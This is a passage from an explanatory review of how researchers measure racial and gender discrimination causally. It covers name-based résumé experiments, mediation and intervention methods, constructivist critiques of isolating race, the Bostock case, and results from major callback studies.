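Dafoe and colleagues also repeated a study of attitudes to welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. Adding a rating of the applicant's quality as a worker reduced the differences in what respondents believed about her, but differences remained in whether they thought she had grown up poor and whether she was likely to have another child soon. The samples were small, with 156 people in the basic version and 312 in the version with ratings. It is also hard to make race depend on chance, as the shooting did for democracy, because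 no plausible accident changes an applicant's race without changing her background.

Exclusion can hold even when names lead employers to different beliefs about applicants' backgrounds. An employer might read the name Latoya, conclude that the applicant is Black, and assume for that reason that she grew up poor. The belief about poverty is then a consequence of perceived race, and Rose would count acting on it as discrimination. In the callback example, the 1.2 points would then be part of the effect of perceived race. Subtracting them is right only if the name suggests poverty directly, as a name common among poor white families might.

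A placebo test cannot distinguish these cases, because respondents would say that the applicant grew up poor in both. In their main analysis, Dafoe and colleagues assume that beliefs about the attribute do not affect background beliefs. Researchers could learn more by comparing two white names, one common in rich families and one common in poor families. If employers treated them alike, a direct signal of class would probably not explain much of the racial gap.

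Researchers could instead choose Black and white names from families of similar social class. Rose warns that this may also shrink the difference in perceived race between the names, because people use class to judge race. A smaller gap in callbacks could mean that the original names conveyed class, or that the new names have a weaker first stage, meaning a smaller effect on perceived race. Measuring how people perceive the race of each name would help distinguish these explanations.

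### When more detail makes a case less believable

Researchers can respond to violations of exclusion by adding details until people have little left to infer, but each added detail makes the combination more likely to seem strange. Dafoe and colleagues call this the plausibility constraint and give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials.

Résumés can have the same problem. An employer who reads a woman's name on an application that mentions ten years as a Catholic priest may think the name is a mistake, which makes the first stage weak. Or the employer may suspect a test and behave better than usual. Leavitt's point that an unusual case file can still be meaningful does not solve this problem, because an employer can understand an application without believing it.

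Researchers can leave out combinations that people find unrealistic, but their results then apply only to the combinations that remain, which may be few in some fields. If almost nobody with a certain work history belongs to one of the groups, researchers may have no believable way to vary the signal for applicants with that history.

Extra details can also make background beliefs less alike. Dafoe and colleagues consider specifying in the nuclear weapons scenario that the country is in the Middle East. This holds beliefs about region constant. But the negative correlation between democracy and a Muslim majority is stronger there than worldwide, so respondents would then infer more about the country's religion from the word "democracy".

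### What to hold fixed

Even a believable detail can weaken the first stage. Rose imagines two applicants, Emily and Latisha, who both graduated from Harvard in mathematics with the highest honours. An employer may perceive less racial difference between them than if the employer knew only their names. If the employer then treats them equally, we cannot conclude that race doesn't matter to that employer.

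The same thing can happen when analysts adjust for differences between real workers. Rose illustrates this with 1,905 Black and white Americans from a long-running survey, all in their late twenties or early thirties in 2011. Interviewers rated their skin on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). In a separate project, up to six listeners heard a recording of each person and guessed the speaker's race. The speech column below shows how much the share of listeners who thought they heard a Black speaker differed between Black and white respondents. The last two columns divide the wage gap by the skin-shade gap and the speech gap, respectively.

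| Adjusting for | Wage gap (log points) | Gap in skin shade | Gap in speech | Wage gap per unit of skin shade | Wage gap per unit of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.248 | 4.289 | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.87 |
| Sex, birth year and region | 0.202 | 4.209 | 0.164 | 0.048 | 1.23 |
| The same and education | 0.115 | 4.167 | 0.143 | 0.028 | 0.80 |
| The same and aptitude test scores | 0.047 | 4.095 | 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.42 |

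Black workers earn about 22% less than white workers before adjustment and about 5% less with all the controls. The 5% gap is not statistically significant. The usual interpretation is that differences in skills explain most of the original gap.

However, the controls also reduce the gap in speech by 61%. Black and white workers with the same education and test scores, from the same region, sound more alike than Black and white workers in general. If employers perceive race entirely through speech, the right figures to compare are those in the last column, which show the wage gap per unit of speech. The ordinary wage gap falls by 81%, but the gap per unit of speech falls by only 51%, from 0.87 to 0.42. Adjusting only for sex, birth year and region makes it larger.

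Using skin shade as the proxy has almost no effect on the reduction in the wage gap, because the controls barely change the gap in skin shade. Rose writes that the reduction would be 40% smaller using speech and 5% smaller using skin shade, but the figures in the table give about 36% and 1%.

These ratios are poor estimates of discrimination. Taken literally, a ratio of 0.87 means that a worker whom every listener took to be Black would earn 58% less than one whom no listener did. That difference is implausibly large, probably because employers also perceive race in other ways. Speech may also affect pay directly in jobs that involve talking to customers, and accents were not randomly assigned. Rose presents the calculation as an illustration and accepts that recorded race, skin shade and speech may all be imperfect measures of perceived race. The calculation still shows that a wage gap can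 shrink partly because the racial contrast has shrunk.

Analysts therefore need a reason for each control beyond the fact that the data include it. One approach is to argue that a single measure captures everything that ought to matter. Rose gives the example of research by Goncalves and Mello, which found that Florida Highway Patrol officers were less likely to reduce the penalty for minority drivers than for white drivers caught at the same speed. An officer could object that some drivers were ruder or had been speeding for longer. Data on rudeness might show whether some drivers were ruder, but not whether rude drivers should pay higher fines.

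The argument is harder to make when decision-makers cannot observe the measure that ought to matter. A judge deciding on bail does not know whether a defendant will break the law before trial and must estimate the risk from the case file. To compare defendants who pose an equal risk, we have to say which information the judge should use in that estimate. Rose cites research suggesting that a criminal record, which seems an obvious choice, can itself affect how people perceive someone's race.

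### One path or the total effect

A signal can meet all these conditions and still carry only part of the attribute's influence, because the attribute may also affect the decision in other ways. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) splits a treatment into components that someone could change separately, which provides a way to work out which part an experiment measures.

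Their example is smoking. Cigarettes contain nicotine and other harmful substances. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances cause them without affecting blood pressure. Smokers now get both, and non-smokers get neither. A nicotine-free cigarette would deliver only the other substances, so comparing people who smoked it with non-smokers would measure the effect of smoking that does not involve blood pressure, without controlling anyone's blood pressure.

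We can split gender in the hiring example the same way, into the gender that the name indicates to the employer and whatever affects qualifications. To keep the numbers simple, assume that every woman now has a woman's name and every man a man's name. As before, 60% of men and 30% of women have the required degree, and the second employer throws out a third of the qualified applications with a woman's name. The table shows the share of applicants who would get an interview under each combination.

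| | Men's qualifications | Women's qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 60% | 30% |
| Woman's name | 40% | 20% |

The total effect of being a woman is a loss of 40 percentage points, from 60% to 20%. An experiment that changes only the name finds a loss of 20 points if the researchers give the résumés men's qualifications and 10 points if they use women's. The experiment measures only one path from gender to the decision. If women and men were equally likely to have the degree, the two columns would be the same, and the effect of the name would equal the total effect of gender.

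The employer's records contain only two of the four combinations, men with men's names and women with women's names. Under certain conditions, we can still calculate the others. For a woman's name with men's qualifications, we take the interview rate for women at each level of qualification and weight it by how common that level is among men:

Σₘ P(R = 1 | A = woman, M = m) × P(M = m | A = man) = (2/3 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.4) = 40%.

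Here M is whether the applicant has the degree. For the name to represent the direct path from gender to the decision, three things must be true:

- In the records, the name always matches the applicant's gender.
- Gender affects the decision only through the name and qualifications.
- The name does not affect qualifications.

The calculation also requires that no unrecorded trait affects both qualifications and the decision.

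The last condition on the list fails if firms have given internships more readily to people with men's names. If gender also affects experience in other ways, both components affect experience. Robins and colleagues prove that we cannot then use the records to work out what would happen under the missing combinations. For example, we would not know how much experience women would have had if they had men's names, because no woman in the records has one.

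When name and gender match perfectly, the name is easy to interpret, but the records contain no examples of one changing without the other. Experimenters can create those examples by combining names and qualifications at random. Robins and colleagues see this as a major advantage of splitting treatments, because a future experiment could show that the calculated 40% is wrong.

A component can be an experience rather than a signal. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* applies the same method to a basketball question in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college-admissions test, which about 27% more boys than girls answered correctly. Here the component is exposure to male-dominated sports, which a teacher could change with a short lesson on the rules of basketball. The lesson would change what pupils know without changing what anyone believes about their gender. Its effect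 would show how far unfamiliarity with the sport explains wrong answers, but it would not be the total effect of being a girl.

Estimating this effect from existing test results requires assuming that every boy had a lot of exposure to such sports and every girl had little. The paper suggests this was probably true in the 1980s, but that's hard to accept, since some girls played basketball. If 90% of boys and 30% of girls had a lot of exposure, the difference in exposure would be 0.60, not 1. The gap in test results between boys and girls of equal ability would then understate the effect of exposure, just as the gap in callbacks understates the effect of a full shift in perceived race.

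### When nobody randomizes the proxy

In *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding*, Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) separate a person's actual race from the race their job application indicates. They ask what would happen if applicants removed signs of a non-white race from their résumés, a practice known as résumé whitening. Whitening may lead to more interviews, but interviewers who meet the applicants may still discriminate.

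Suppose that half the applicants are Black and half are white, all with the same qualifications. Employers interview 40% of the white applicants and hire half of those they interview. They interview 20% of the Black applicants and hire 30% of those. So 20% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants get a job.

If every application indicated that the applicant was white, employers would interview 40% of the Black applicants too. They would still hire only 30% of those they interviewed, so 12% of Black applicants would get a job. Changing the application would close 6 points of the 14-point gap. The other 8 points come from what happens at the interview, which changing the application doesn't affect.

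Wen and colleagues show how to calculate such results from records. Leaving out other recorded traits, the formula is

E[Y(white)] = Σₘ P(M = m | A = white) × Σₐ E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(A = a),

where M is whether the applicant gets an interview and Y is whether they get the job. In the example, this is 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 16% of all applicants, compared with the 13% who actually get a job.

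The formula can be right even if unrecorded historical causes affect both a person's race and their chance of getting the job. According to *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025), the method allows unmeasured common causes of the attribute and the final outcome, but not of the attribute and the intermediate step (here the interview), or of the intermediate step and the outcome.

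The last of these is a serious restriction in hiring. Employers may already interview the most impressive Black applicants, based on information in their applications that the data leave out. The additional applicants they would interview after whitening would then be less impressive, and employers would hire fewer than 30% of them, so the estimate of 12% would be too high.

The method also assumes that the race indicated on the application always matches the applicant's race in the data. Applicants who already whiten their résumés violate this assumption, and they are the reason for asking the question. An experiment that randomized the race indicated on applications would avoid both problems when measuring who gets an interview. But fictitious applicants can't attend interviews, so the experiment could not measure who gets the job.

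## Can a protected attribute be separated from its signals?

In an experiment on names, researchers treat race as separate from the rest of the application, so that they can vary race and hold the rest fixed. Some critics deny that race or gender can be separated from everything else in this way. They accept that researchers can vary names, faces and case files, but they dispute what the results mean. Their objection does not rely on Holland's rule that a cause must be something that could be manipulated.

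### An island of Royals

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) imagines an island where everyone is either a Royal or a non-Royal. Royals wear purple capes, carry sticks, hold the most prestigious jobs and decide what counts as good taste. When a Royal comes along the sidewalk, non-Royals step into the road.

A visiting anthropologist wants to know why non-Royals step into the road when a Royal passes. They might be making room on a narrow sidewalk, or they might like walking in the road. If she takes away a Royal's cape and stick, people may stop making way, but she has changed more than one isolated trait, because the islanders no longer see a Royal. To recognize stepping aside as deference, she has to know what a Royal is on this island, including who gets the good jobs and what the cape stands for.

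Kohler-Hausmann thinks race is similar. She holds the constructivist view that racial categories come from social history, such as slavery and segregation, and not from biology. Most academics and judges say they accept this view. Skin colour and names only mark who belongs to a category. In her view, researchers who claim to have isolated "the effect of race" have reduced race to markers like the stars on the Sneetches' bellies. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the same objection applies to Pearl's question of what an employer would have done if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same.

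Kohler-Hausmann's second argument is that "discrimination" is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a "thick ethical concept", one that, like "chivalry", describes an action and judges it at the same time. She defines discrimination as an action or practice that acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. To apply this definition, we need to know what the category is and what fairness requires, and we can't learn either from a causal effect. A white driver let off for speeding may correctly believe that the police would have ticketed a Black driver. To call this discrimination, we also have to believe that the police should treat the two drivers alike.

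She says correspondence experiments can certainly provide evidence of discrimination. They do so because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response whatever their race. A finding of discrimination therefore depends on that belief as well as on the gap in callbacks.

### Causes and constituents

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies this argument to causal graphs. It distinguishes what causes a thing from what constitutes it, meaning what makes it the thing it is. When a thrown rock breaks a window, the throw and the break are separate events, and the throw comes first. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom bonded together are a water molecule, so they do not cause it the way the throw causes the break. Removing a hydrogen atom produces a hydroxide ion, which may behave quite differently,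 rather than water with one property changed.

The distinction can matter in a complaint of discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann mentions an employer who says he dismissed a woman because she needed physical accommodations to do her job, not because she was pregnant. The physical changes that create those needs are part of what pregnancy is, but his excuse might look reasonable if we drew pregnancy and the needs as separate variables.

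Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem for causal graphs. Suppose a graph has an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, and arrows from both to some outcome. Under the assumption of modularity, we can set one variable without changing the other equations. We could therefore send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. This is implausible, because a religion without the Mass would not be Catholicism as we know it.

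A researcher can easily vary Mass attendance for one person. Many Catholics never go to Mass, and the researcher can tell an employer that an applicant is one of them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this but argue that Mass remains a Catholic practice whatever any individual does. An employer's reaction to someone who attends Mass therefore cannot be separated from Catholicism.

Leaving out noise, the Berkeley admissions graph has two equations, D = f(S) for choice of department and A = g(S, D) for admission, where S is sex. To separate the direct effect of sex from its effect through department, we change D and assume that g stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If women and men applied to mathematics in equal numbers, sex would mean something different, and admissions committees might respond to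 it differently. If they did, an answer that assumes an unchanged g would be wrong about that world, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt we could use it to judge whether admissions are discriminatory in ours.

They also argue that the direct effect of sex on admission is a special kind of wrong only because of the indirect effects. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be irrational and unkind, but earlobes have no wider social meaning, so this would not be the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination. It would be more like sex discrimination if society treated people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics. A graph that separates sex from its effects on careers and choice of department therefore separates it from the facts that make sex discrimination so serious.

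These arguments are most convincing when a counterfactual changes a whole society. Changing the name on one application does not change what mathematics or sex means to an admissions committee, so g can stay the same. The earlobe example shows that a causal effect is not enough for discrimination in the full sense, but the officer still rejects people because of their earlobes, and an experiment could detect that effect.

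### The same arrest record

Greiner and Rubin avoid some of these problems by studying perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reply in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* by asking what a perception of race contains.

They imagine a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. In one version she has a pointed hat and warts on her nose, and in the other she has neither. The movements are identical, but people who see the first version see a witch casting a spell with a wand, while those who see the second see a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. The hat and warts change what action people see, not only whether they think she is a witch.

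Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race often works in the same way. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the person who pushed was Black. In a study of prosecutors, researchers usually define the effect of perceived race as

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where Y is whether the prosecutor files charges, D is whether the prosecutor perceives the defendant as Black (b) or white (w), and X is the rest of the file, such as the number of previous arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace X = x with DX = bx in the first term and DX = wx in the second. This notation indicates that the prosecutor reads a Black defendant's record or a white defendant's record, and never a record that belongs to nobody.

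Suppose police make arrests for one in five of the minor offences that Black people commit and one in ten of those that white people commit. Two previous arrests then suggest about 10 offences by a Black defendant and 20 by a white one. One prosecutor charges anybody with at least two previous arrests, while another charges anybody who has probably committed at least 15 offences.

| | Both defendants have 2 previous arrests | Both have probably committed 10 offences |
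|---|---|---|
| First prosecutor (counts arrests) | Charges both | Charges only the Black defendant, who has 2 arrests to the white defendant's 1 |
| Second prosecutor (estimates offences) | Charges only the white defendant | Charges neither |

If we hold arrests fixed, the first prosecutor seems fair and the second seems biased against white defendants. If we hold estimated offences fixed, the second seems fair and the first seems biased against Black defendants. To choose between these comparisons, we have to decide whether prosecutors should take unequal policing into account when they read an arrest record. Better data on arrests or offences would not settle that question.

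Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people with similar arrest charges and records at similar rates, and concluded that perceived race had little effect. Another study found that, among people arrested for misdemeanours with the same charges and number of previous arrests, prosecutors charged white people more often than Black people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that we cannot tell whether either result shows discrimination or its absence until we say how prosecutors ought to treat people with matching records.

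Whether race can be separated from its signals also affects which variables count as confounders. Researchers often adjust for criminal record and socioeconomic status to isolate the effect of race. But if perceiving someone as Black includes beliefs about their record and status, the adjustment removes part of the treatment. There may be a good moral reason to remove it, such as that defendants with the same record should be treated alike. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object only when researchers present such a moral choice as a statistical one.

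Matching two files can even create a new difference between them. Suppose a prosecutor reads two files, one about a Black man and one about a white man, both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location unremarkable for the Black man but surprising for the white man.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that how much a perception of race contains is an empirical question. Researchers can study it by asking people what they infer from a name or a face, and the answer may vary by setting. If researchers randomly assign a race to otherwise identical files, the average difference in charging is well defined under either notation. But the new notation affects whether we may say that everything except race was the same.

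### Fired for marrying a man

The outcome of *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a major American case, depended on the choice of what to hold fixed. In *Bostock* and two related cases, the Supreme Court had to decide whether Title VII's ban on discrimination "because of" sex protects gay and transgender employees. An earlier case, *Manhart*, had set out a test that one justice called extremely simple. The test is whether the employer would have treated the person differently "but for that person's sex".

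*What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* (Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, 2020) describes how the two sides applied the but-for test. Pamela Karlan, a lawyer for the employees, asked the justices to imagine a man and a woman who each tell their employer that they married Bill last weekend. The employer fires the man and gives the woman a few days off. Karlan argued that the employer fired the man because of his sex, since he would have kept his job if he had been a woman.

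The employers and the federal government replied that this comparison changes two things, sex and sexual orientation. They wanted to compare the man with a woman in a same-sex relationship instead. The employer would have fired her too, so under that comparison sex made no difference.

| | Spouse is a man | Spouse is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Employee is a man | Employer fires him | Employer keeps him |
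| Employee is a woman | Employer keeps her | Employer fires her |

Karlan compares the two cells in the first column. The employers compare the top left cell with the bottom right one.

Let S be the employee's sex, T the spouse's sex, and O whether the two are the same. Any two of these variables determine the third, so we can describe the employer's rule in two ways:

- Fire the employee if S = T.
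- Fire the employee if O = "same".

Changing S while holding T fixed always changes the decision in the first description, while changing S with O held fixed never does in the second. Yet both descriptions give the same decision for every possible employee, so neither the firm's records nor an experiment covering all four combinations could show which is correct.

Averaging the effect over employees does not help either. If the firm has 100 employees in each cell, it fires 100 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women. Changing everyone's sex while keeping their spouses would save the 200 employees who were fired and get the other 200 fired, so the average effect is zero even though every employee's outcome changes. Changing everyone's sex while keeping their orientation would not change anyone's outcome. One of the employers argued along these lines that its policy favoured neither sex.

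Karlan's comparison keeps the same spouse and changes the employee's sex. Dembroff and colleagues point out that this also changes what the marriage means, since marrying Bill defies a social expectation for a man and meets one for a woman. Her comparison is therefore not obviously better than the employers', which keeps the defiance and changes the spouse. Dembroff and colleagues argue that the choice between the two depends on whether employers should be free to punish people who defy such expectations, and that no neutral inquiry into causes can settle that.

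The employers gave their own example, a man who uses the women's showers at work. A rule that separates showers by sex looks like sex discrimination if we compare him with a woman who uses the women's showers, but not if we compare him with a woman who uses the men's showers. Anyone who wants to protect the married man and also keep separate showers therefore needs a reason to treat the cases differently that the but-for test does not provide.

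The Court ruled for the employees in 2020. Under its rule, as Kipps (2025) summarizes it in *Bear-stock*, an employer's decision was because of sex if changing the employee's sex changes the decision. Later courts can see from this rule which comparison to make, but the Court adopted it by interpreting a statute, not by discovering a further fact about what caused the firing.

Dembroff and colleagues also wanted the employees to win, but they think the test can fail. They imagine an employer who fires both men and women for being emotive, sensitive and caring, because he looks down on qualities he considers effeminate. Changing an employee's sex would not save their job, though the firing may still be because of sex. Dembroff and colleagues would instead ask what society expects of women and men, whether those expectations explain the decision, and whether the decision is wrongful in the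 way the law forbids. They still find it useful to imagine a change of sex, since it can reveal which behaviour people judge differently in women and men.

### Giving a non-Royal a cape

Weinberger agrees that facts about the married man cannot tell us which comparison to use, but he denies that all counterfactual tests of socially constructed categories face this problem. On the island, he argues, we could give a non-Royal a cape and a stick and see whether other non-Royals step aside. If the disguise is convincing and they do, royal status affects how people behave on that sidewalk.

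The test would be important to anyone who was unsure whether the islanders treated the two groups differently, though it does not show why Royals are privileged or whether the custom is wrong. The test can work even if wearing a cape is not what makes someone a Royal, just as a dealer's listing is not what makes a painting genuine.

This reply works for the island, though the anthropologist has to know what a cape means there before she can design the test. Weinberger accepts this dependence, and also that in some settings researchers cannot change one signal without affecting the others. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics commissioned a play in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many audience members reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the real one, and some wondered why he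 smiled so much.

This might suggest that viewers of the real debate were not biased against Clinton. But people may judge a smile differently in a man, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. His other gestures might need changing for the same reason, and there is no clear place to stop. With enough changes, the play would show only how viewers treat male and female politicians in general, not how they would have treated Clinton as a man. The same difficulty can arise in a job interview if an employer rejects a Black applicant for an inappropriate joke that a white applicant might have got away with.

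A name on a résumé is much easier to isolate, as long as nothing else in the application reveals the applicant's race. Weinberger therefore thinks causal questions about race make sense in some settings but not others, with many borderline cases.

He also argues that the law needs such questions. Employers may generally reject applicants they personally dislike, so a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish those rejections from rejections because of race. It couldn't do so if changing an applicant's race meant changing everything about them. Kohler-Hausmann would distinguish the cases by what race means in society. That explains why rejecting someone because of race is worse, but we still need to know whether that happened, and it helps to ask what the employer would have done if the applicant's race had been different.

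The employer who despises effeminate behaviour is a harder case for Weinberger, who says that a complaint of racial discrimination is weaker if the person would have been treated similarly as a member of another race. The parallel claim about sex would weaken the complaints of the people this employer fired, because he would have treated them similarly if they had been of the other sex. A counterfactual about their behaviour is still useful, namely that he would have kept them if they had seemed less emotive.

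### What the sides still disagree about

Other researchers accept that tests of discrimination involve moral choices and make those choices openly. Rose shares Kohler-Hausmann's constructivist view of race but uses it to build a causal model of discrimination. He asks researchers to justify each variable they hold fixed. Weinberger likewise says that ignoring the path through qualifications rests on the normative assumption that an employer does not discriminate by considering them.

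This is close to what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask for. They write that empirical tests of discrimination are neither impossible nor misguided, but that researchers must state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires. So, at least for written applications, the disagreement is over what to call the results of such tests, not whether the tests are possible.

Suppose changing a white name to a Black one lowers callbacks by 3 percentage points. Both sides can accept that figure and regard it as evidence of discrimination. Weinberger would call it an effect of race, and Greiner and Rubin would call it an effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object to either description if it implied that the applicants were identical in every other way the employer cared about. On their account, the 3 points measure how differently employers treat applicants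 who, according to a particular view of fairness, deserve the same treatment.

For a simple experiment on names, this may make little practical difference, because few people would defend the gap. It matters more when the view of fairness is controversial. In the lawsuit against Harvard that ended affirmative action in American university admissions, expert witnesses on both sides spoke of racial "tips" and "penalties". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that a tip or a penalty is a departure from a baseline of equal treatment, and that neither expert mentioned the moral assumptions behind that baseline.

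## What have experiments with names and other cues found about human decisions?

Before researchers relied on names, they often sent pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to interview for the same jobs. They matched the actors on traits such as height, dress and dialect, and trained them for several days. The minority applicants tended to do worse. But Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) point out in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* that the actors knew what the study was about, so their beliefs about employers could affect how they behaved. Training also could not make two people identical. Written applications avoid both problems because researchers can put different names on the same résumé, but the employer must then guess the applicant's race from the name alone.

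### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

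The researchers chose the first names using the two sources described earlier, Massachusetts birth certificates from between 1974 and 1979 and a survey in which 30 people in Chicago judged each name. They then added surnames such as Walsh and Washington. The table shows how often employers called back the 4,870 applicants.

| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 points |
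| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 points |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 points |

Applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than applicants with Black-sounding names, about the same increase as eight more years of work experience would bring. 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks, so most employers had no chance to show a preference. White applicants got more callbacks than Black applicants at 8.4% of all advertisements, and fewer at 3.5%.

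A stronger résumé helped applicants with white names but made little difference to those with Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that employers with a large pile of résumés may stop reading when they see a Black name, and so never see the qualifications. This would explain the pattern, but no one observed how the employers read the résumés.

The names probably conveyed race well, since people in Chicago had associated them with the intended race. A bigger concern is that they may also have conveyed class. In Massachusetts, 61% of girls with the experiment's Black names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 70% of all Black girls and 92% of girls with the experiment's white names.

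Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore checked whether names from less educated families got fewer callbacks than other names of the same race and gender, and found that, if anything, they got more. Employers called back 2.2% of applicants named Aisha and 9.1% of those named Latonya, although 77% of mothers of Aishas had finished high school, compared with 31% of mothers of Latonyas. A good address also helped Black applicants no more than white ones, which is surprising if Black names hurt mainly by suggesting poverty.

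This evidence suggests that class is not the whole explanation, but it is too weak to rule out a modest effect of class. Each group had at most nine names, with about 200 résumés for each woman's name and 70 for each man's, and none of the correlations with mothers' education was statistically significant.

### The spread across 108 companies

An average gap does not show whether most employers discriminate a little or a few discriminate a lot. Researchers could investigate this in the Fortune 500 experiment described earlier because they applied to each company many times. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) analyses the results for 108 companies, with up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county.

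Within 30 days, employers contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. After adjusting for small differences between the applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 points, which was 50% of the contact rate for Black names in their experiment. Much of the contrast between 9% and 50% comes from the contact rate, which was nearly three times as high in the newer experiment. The remaining difference could reflect the period, the size of the employers or the choice of names.

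With about 500 applications from each racial group, a company that treated everyone alike could easily show a gap of 2 points by chance. After correcting for this noise, Kline and colleagues estimate that the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, almost as large as the average gap. Most companies seem to discriminate mildly, and the worst fifth account for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

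Kline and colleagues also identify 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one company in this list. They calculate that discrimination occurred in at least 20% of the vacancies at these companies, compared with at least 7% in the experiment as a whole, which suggests that the companies' racial gaps don't come only from a few very biased local managers.

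The average is especially misleading for gender. Employers contacted men and women at nearly the same rate overall, but the gap between the two rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. The evidence was strong enough to identify only one company as discriminating by gender, a clothing retailer that favoured women.

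Racial gaps in callbacks were smaller at companies that called applicants back from a few central phone numbers. Centralized hiring may reduce discrimination, but the researchers did not randomize how companies hire, so these companies may differ in other ways.

The experiment used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender, and Kline and colleagues could not detect any difference in contact rates between names within a combination. They conclude that the names mainly convey race and gender. This makes it less likely that the results depend on quirks of particular names, such as an employer's dislike of how one sounds. The names could still signal class, since comparing the Black names with one another would not reveal this if they all suggested a poorer background to a similar degree.

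### Which names people read as Black

In both experiments, the researchers deliberately chose distinctive names, but many others have taken less care. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 correspondence experiments since 1970 that used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five of the researchers had tested how people perceived the names.

Gaddis asked 7,881 Americans online what race or ethnicity they associated with a series of names. The 80 Black first names came mostly from New York birth records. For nearly all of these names, more than half of the children with the name in those records had Black mothers. Respondents read the names as Black 75% of the time when no surname was given. Adding a typically Black surname raised this to 82.5%, and adding a typically white one lowered it to 66.5%.

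Mothers' education made a larger difference. Respondents recognized names 91.8% of the time when the children given them had the least educated mothers, but only 59.5% of the time when the children had the most educated mothers. Mothers' education can differ even between names with the same share of Black mothers. About 92% of the children with each of the names DaQuan and Jabari had Black mothers, but 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'.

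Rose gives a sharper contrast from the same research. About 80% of girls with either the name Bria or the name Tamika are Black according to their birth records, but mothers of Brias are almost four times as likely as mothers of Tamikas to have some college education. Close to 90% of respondents associated Tamika with being Black, but fewer than 30% did so for Bria.

A name that signals race more weakly produces a smaller gap in callbacks, so researchers who used Bria in a small experiment might well report no discrimination when they would have detected it with Tamika.

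Three teams studied how employers treat degrees from for-profit colleges, at around the same time and in many of the same cities, but reached different conclusions about race. Their choice of names may help explain the difference. The team that found no racial discrimination had signalled a Black applicant with a generic or typically white first name and a typically Black surname. Gaddis notes that the experiments also differed in other ways.

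Even a name that everyone correctly reads as Black represents only some Black applicants. Of the Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012, only 18.9% had a first name that was more common among children of Black mothers than among children of white mothers. Many others had names such as Joshua or Ashley. An employer may not learn a Black Joshua's race until the interview, so a gap in callbacks for distinctive names could overstate the discrimination he faces at the first stage of hiring and miss any he faces later.

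### What else a name conveys

The names that signal race most clearly are also the most likely to signal class. Gaddis cites the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt (2004), who found in Californian birth records that children with more distinctively Black names tended to come from poorer neighbourhoods and have less educated parents. In five surveys with a total of 11,530 respondents, Americans also tended to think that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes.

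Tamika and Bria illustrate the trade-off that Rose warns about, since the name less likely to suggest a poor family is also a much weaker signal of race. Employers' beliefs about class are a problem for the experiment only if the name suggests class directly, not if employers infer poverty from race.

Gaddis's results also make Bertrand and Mullainathan's test of class harder to interpret. Names from less educated families should get fewer callbacks if employers penalize low class, but also if employers are more likely to read those names as Black. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead found a slight tendency toward more callbacks for these names. This could be partly because their Chicago survey had already removed the names with the weakest racial signal, and partly due to chance.

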